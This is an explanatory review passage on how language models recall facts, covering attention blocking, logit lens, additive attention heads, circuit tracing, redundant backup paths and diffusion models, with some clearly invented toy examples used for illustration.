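None of these results shows that a model stores a fact in one particular layer. To show that, a researcher would have to remove something from the layer's weights and find that no test she can devise recovers the fact, including new wordings, multiple-choice questions, learned prompts and probes. Other facts about the same subject would have to survive, since otherwise she might only have stopped the model from recognising the name. Removing the same amount from other layers would also have to leave the fact in place, a comparison that Hase and colleagues found missing from most earlier work.

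## Can the recall of a fact be traced from prompt to next word?

Researchers can trace how a model recalls a fact without knowing which weights store it. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", they can find when information moves from one token to another, what the hidden states contain at that point, and which components raise the score of "Apple". Critics of localisation want this kind of account because a list of important layers doesn't explain what those layers do.

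### Three steps from the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP modules add a wide range of information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the answer from the subject's hidden state. The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

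To find out when information moves, the team blocked attention between chosen tokens. An attention head computes a score for every available token and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Setting one score to minus infinity makes that token's weight zero and scales up the others proportionally so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a head at "by" gives 60% of its weight to the subject, "Beats Music", 30% to "owned" and 10% to "by" itself. Blocking the subject raises the other two weights to 75% and 25%.

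The researchers cut the last token off from parts of the prompt across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Cutting it off from the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle to upper layers. Cutting it off from the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject. *Relation Before Entity* later reported a similar order in four model architectures.

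To see what the subject's hidden state contains by then, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. This method treats a hidden state h from the middle of the model as if it were the final one:

p = softmax(E h)

where E contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities give a rough description of the state. Unlike the Jacobian lens, the method makes no allowance for what later layers usually do to a hidden state.

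After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the hidden state at the last token of "Iron Man" gave high ranks to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, gave high ranks to "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also to "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so not every highly ranked word reflects a fact about the subject.

To avoid relying on human judgement, the team calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token. It was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J when they instead projected the average of the subject's initial token vectors. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP modules to zero reduced the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. So most of the added information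 depends on the early MLP modules.

They then projected the outputs of the attention and MLP modules at the last token of the prompt onto the vocabulary. The model's final answer ranked first in the attention output of at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP output. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average before attention extracted it, so the attention heads do more than copy the top-ranked word.

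Some attention heads may also supply part of the fact. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's parameters by themselves linked one of the tokens in the subject's name to the answer. This test applies the head to the initial token vectors, but in a real run the head receives a hidden state that earlier layers have changed. The result therefore gives some indirect support to the idea that attention heads store facts.

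Blocking attention can also miss information about the subject that may have reached other tokens in earlier layers. The more serious gap in the account is that for almost a third of the prompts, no layer's attention output ranked the answer first. The model still answered these prompts correctly, so it must have combined several contributions.

### Adding up scores

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how such contributions combine in Pythia-2.8B, an open model. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

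A head's contribution to an answer's score is a weighted sum over the tokens it copies from, so the researchers split it up by token. Leaving out the rescaling step, the part of the score of answer y that head j draws from token i is

c = αᵢ (u_y · M_j hᵢ)

where αᵢ is the head's weight on that token, hᵢ is the token's hidden state, M_j is the head's transformation and u_y is the vocabulary vector for y. This shows whether a head raises "Italy" because of what it copies from "Colosseum" or because of what it copies from "country".

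They found three types of attention head. Subject heads draw at least ten times as much of the right answer's score from the subject as from the relation, and promote words associated with the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads do the reverse and promote many possible answers, such as the names of countries. Mixed heads draw on both. The MLP modules at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind, without particularly favouring the correct one.

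These invented scores show how the model can get the right answer even though no component ranks it first. The example omits the mixed heads to keep the sum short.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain | China | Probability of "Italy" from this row alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 21% |
| MLP modules at the last token | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 21% |
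| Sum | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 76% |

The subject heads prefer "Rome", the relation heads "China" and the MLP modules "Spain". Only "Italy" gets a substantial score from all three.

The real model's rankings are consistent with this explanation. After the prompt about the Colosseum, Pythia-2.8B ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Albania" is a country but not the one the Colosseum is in, and "Rome" is associated with the Colosseum but isn't a country.

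One of the subject heads promotes "basketball" even after the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This helps to distinguish this account from the earlier one, because no head should promote "basketball" here if attention heads extracted only the attribute that the prompt asks for. The relation heads don't promote "basketball", so part of the selection happens when the model adds the scores together. The relation heads also seem not to depend on the subject. When the researchers replaced the values of the top few relation heads with their values from other prompts, the model did no worse on average.

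Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models work this way because several shallow computations are easier to learn than one long one. They compare the models to a program that checks whether a number is divisible by 6. The program could add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive total, although neither check is enough by itself.

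The account may also help explain the reversal curse. The heads that extract "Italy" from "Colosseum" don't extract "Colosseum" from "Italy", so training on one direction needn't improve the other. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence indirect. The explanation also only partly fits Calderon and colleagues' results, since the models they tested did no worse on reverse questions when the questions were multiple-choice.

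The study doesn't measure how much each kind of component matters overall, and the factor of ten it uses to separate the types of head is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. However, preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division found in Pythia-2.8B may not hold at the scale of current models.

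### The lookup that nobody could take apart

Neither account explains how the early MLP modules get from the words "Michael Jordan" to basketball. In 2023, researchers tried to explain this at the level of individual neurons, using Pythia-2.8B and the names of about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

The researchers isolated the part of the model that looks up an athlete's sport. For a two-token name, attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the position of the surname. After MLP modules 2 to 6 process the combination, a linear classifier can read the sport from the hidden state. This stripped-down version gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

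The MLP modules can't do this by simply adding up evidence from the two names. A linear lookup that recognised both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players would also have to recognise at least one of the made-up players Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The modules therefore need to detect particular combinations of names. A single neuron could do that by computing

n = max(0, m + j − 1)

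where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of his names.

If the model worked like this, each name-detecting neuron could supply everything the model knows about the athlete in one step. The team tested several consequences of this idea, and most were false. Cutting the connections between the MLP modules damaged the answers, so later modules depend on results from earlier ones. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly different from those that mattered for eight other facts about him. Among the neurons with a direct effect on the sport, typically only about 23% of a neuron's response to a combination of names arose in the neuron itself, and earlier modules had computed the rest.

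The team also considered a two-stage process, in which the first modules scramble each name into a distinctive code and later modules look up the code. If the two stages were fully separate, a probe could not read the sport until the lookup began. But the probe's accuracy improved fairly gradually from one layer to the next. A mixture of the two stages remains possible, though the researchers found it very hard to test.

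One neuron in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's average prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to apparently unrelated Wikipedia text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up. They thought the task itself might be part of the problem. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help predict that George Brett played baseball, so the weights may contain no general rule, only a large table compressed into thousands of neurons. The team recommended treating the early MLP modules as a closed box that turns names into useful hidden states, and studying how the rest of the model uses those states.

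The failure doesn't prove that the lookup is impossible to understand. Five MLP modules with about 10,000 neurons each can represent 1,500 facts in a great many ways, and a larger set of facts might have ruled some of them out. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLP modules that store chosen facts. These modules show one way to store facts, but a trained model may use another. Dugan and colleagues describe the mechanisms of fact storage as still unclear.

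### Replacing neurons with readable features

A neuron that responds to both baseball players and "External links" is hard to use in an explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the MLP modules that is made of features, which are artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and that people can often interpret.

Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP module in that layer and every later one. If aᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the substitute's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

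ŷ^ℓ = Σ W^{k→ℓ} aᵏ, with the sum over k = 1, …, ℓ

Training makes the substitute's output, ŷ^ℓ, as close as possible to the real module's output and penalises the substitute for using many features at once. The researchers trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. About a hundred features are active at each token.

A model that runs on these features does not always match the original. In a test on varied text, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so matching the original was harder than it would be on ordinary text.

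To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error term and fix the attention weights and rescaling at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match does not show whether the features work as the neurons did.

With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a sum. An earlier feature with activation a adds a × w to it, where w is the strength of the connection between the two features. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows and runs from the words of the prompt to the next token.

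Suppose a feature for "Delsk" becomes active when its input exceeds 3.5. A feature for Marovia has an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 1, and a feature for capital cities has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5. Together they contribute 3 + 1 = 4, which is above the threshold. Without the capital feature the total would be 3, and without the Marovia feature it would be 1, both too low. According to the graph, suppressing either feature should therefore switch off the one for "Delsk", and researchers can check this in the original model.

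Ameisen and colleagues give a real example that involves no stored fact. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial in the right position, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym. When the researchers altered features on various prompts, the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

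*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model formed a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because it shows that later steps use the intermediate result as the account predicts.

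The graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". This is a large omission for factual recall, because the relation may influence the answer by directing attention to the subject. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is also why the word "National" has little influence in the acronym graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features and include these explanations in the graphs.

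The graphs are also difficult to work with because of their size. A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Removing the less important parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, but the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so people have to group the features and decide what each group means.

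### Several routes to the same fact

All these accounts describe the route a model takes in a normal run, but it may have others. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* recounts two earlier discoveries of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one component, others took over, which they called the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that became active only when the usual heads failed.

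Self-repair can mislead anyone who measures a component's importance by switching it off. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of "Delsk". When a researcher disables it, a backup head that normally adds nothing now adds 3. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks a quarter as important as it is.

Those findings mostly concerned information moving to the last token. In the 2026 study, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundancy in how models process the subject. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right.

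One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find out how many layers the model needs to process the name, they copy the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all higher layers at the same position. The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 for this prompt.

The researchers next test which of the layers up to that point the model needs. They run a second prompt, about Bill Gates's mother tongue, and save its hidden states. They then send Merkel's states through only a few chosen layers and fill the layers in between with Gates's states. If the answer remains "German", the model didn't need Merkel's information in the layers filled with Gates's states.

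The search starts from the initial token vectors and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. It can't jump to layer 5, because the model then answers "English", but it can jump to layer 4 and from there to layer 8. It continues until the hidden state at the name is sufficient, and the layers where it stopped form a minimal path. To look for a backup path, the researchers repeat the search without requiring it to finish by layer 9.

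| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer (%) | 33.1 | 78.6 |
| Prompts with a different backup path (%) | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Average last layer of the backup path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the backup path, counting the initial vectors | 9.5 | 10.5 |

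Retrieving almost every fact required several layers. Skipping layers was common in Qwen, but two-thirds of Llama's main paths used every layer up to the last one they needed. The evidence that retrieval jumps between separate layers therefore comes largely from Qwen and from the backup paths.

Backup paths were longer and ended much later than main paths. The researchers also combined the start of a main path with the end of a backup path. For about a third of the prompts in each model, at least one such combination worked, so the two paths they found are not the only ones. Their search would have missed many others, because it considers only the longest jump at each step.

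Another experiment complicates the three-step account by showing that later tokens often must draw on the subject's hidden states from earlier layers, not only on the final state those layers prepare for attention heads to read. The team inserted that final state into all later layers while every earlier layer contained the other person's states. The model failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of Llama's main paths and 56% of Qwen's. In about 15% of all paths, correct information had to leave the subject's position at layer 0, before the researchers would have expected the model to have retrieved the answer.

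Hochman and colleagues think their results may explain why localisation and editing disagree. If the model has to transform the subject's hidden state several times, an edit can work at any of the necessary stages, even if the fact comes from somewhere else. This is plausible, but it can't explain every successful edit. Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J worked at nearly every layer they tried, and a minimal path includes only some of a model's layers. Edits to layers off the path would have to work in another way, perhaps by overriding the answer. Researchers could test the explanation by editing the same facts in layers on and off their minimal paths. If both kinds of edit worked equally well, the paths would not explain the disagreement.

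The interventions show that a model can retrieve a fact through the backup paths, but not that it does so in a normal run. The researchers say the paths might be leftovers from training. How deep the paths go depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with an earlier state of the same name, instead of the other person's states, the paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, up from 13.9. Their average length hardly changed.

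### Models that see both sides

Left-to-right models have to process the subject without the words that follow it, whereas attention heads in masked diffusion models can copy from tokens on either side. These models generate text by filling in masked tokens, possibly several at a time.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Yuchen Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of causal tracing on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. They replaced the subject with the placeholder that the model saw in training, rather than adding noise to it. Restoring the first layer's attention recovered 24% of the answer's lost probability, restoring the next eight MLP modules recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. The early MLP modules are thus important in this model too.

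The difference is that the first layer merges the relation into the subject's hidden state, and the MLP modules then look up the combination. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation in the first layer, 84% of that layer's attention effect remained, compared with 21% when the tokens could attend only to one another. Attention recovered 24% of the total effect, so the 84% amounts to about a fifth of the total. They found the same pattern in a second diffusion model, Dream-7B.

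They also found it when they showed the object and hid the subject. A diffusion model can start from whichever name is visible, but a left-to-right model edited at the subject has no matching entry for the object. This suggests an editor for diffusion models should change the fact in both directions. Guo and colleagues built one that fits each edit to many partly hidden versions of the same sentence. It raised the share of correct answers to reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. They report that published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three percentage points on such questions.

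The edits don't prove the account, because training an editor on reversed examples might help even if some details of the account were wrong. But they show that the three steps depend on the order in which a model can process its prompt, so the steps don't describe how all language models recall facts. Left-to-right models may also differ from one another, as Choe and colleagues' results on early attention in Qwen suggest.

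### From the next word to a text

For a one-word answer, these accounts describe the order of the steps as well as their locations, and they make predictions that could have failed, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". But how the early MLP modules perform the lookup is still unexplained, and nobody has shown how to predict which backup route a model will use when a step fails.

Wrong answers are another gap. The studies of the three steps and of minimal paths used only prompts that the models completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues required the right answer to be among the top ten. A full account should explain why a model wrongly names Port Anselm as Marovia's capital. On the additive account, the relation heads may promote Port Anselm and the correct capital equally, while the subject heads promote Port Anselm more strongly because it appears more often with the country's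 name. A researcher could check this by comparing the heads' contributions to the two cities' scores.

The critics mainly want an explanation of choices that the prompt has not already made. Most of these experiments can't provide one, because the prompt gives the subject and the relation and leaves only the object to fill in. Attribution graphs are more promising, since a researcher can build one for any token, including the first word of a new sentence. But each graph explains only one token after one particular text. A paragraph of 200 tokens would need 200 graphs, and changing any token would change the text on which all the later graphs depend.

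A useful next step would be to let a model describe many countries in its own words and build graphs at the points where it starts writing about the capital. If the same features made that topic more likely each time, suppressing them should make the model write about something else, even when it describes new countries. That result would explain why the model chose the topic, which none of the experiments on single facts can do.
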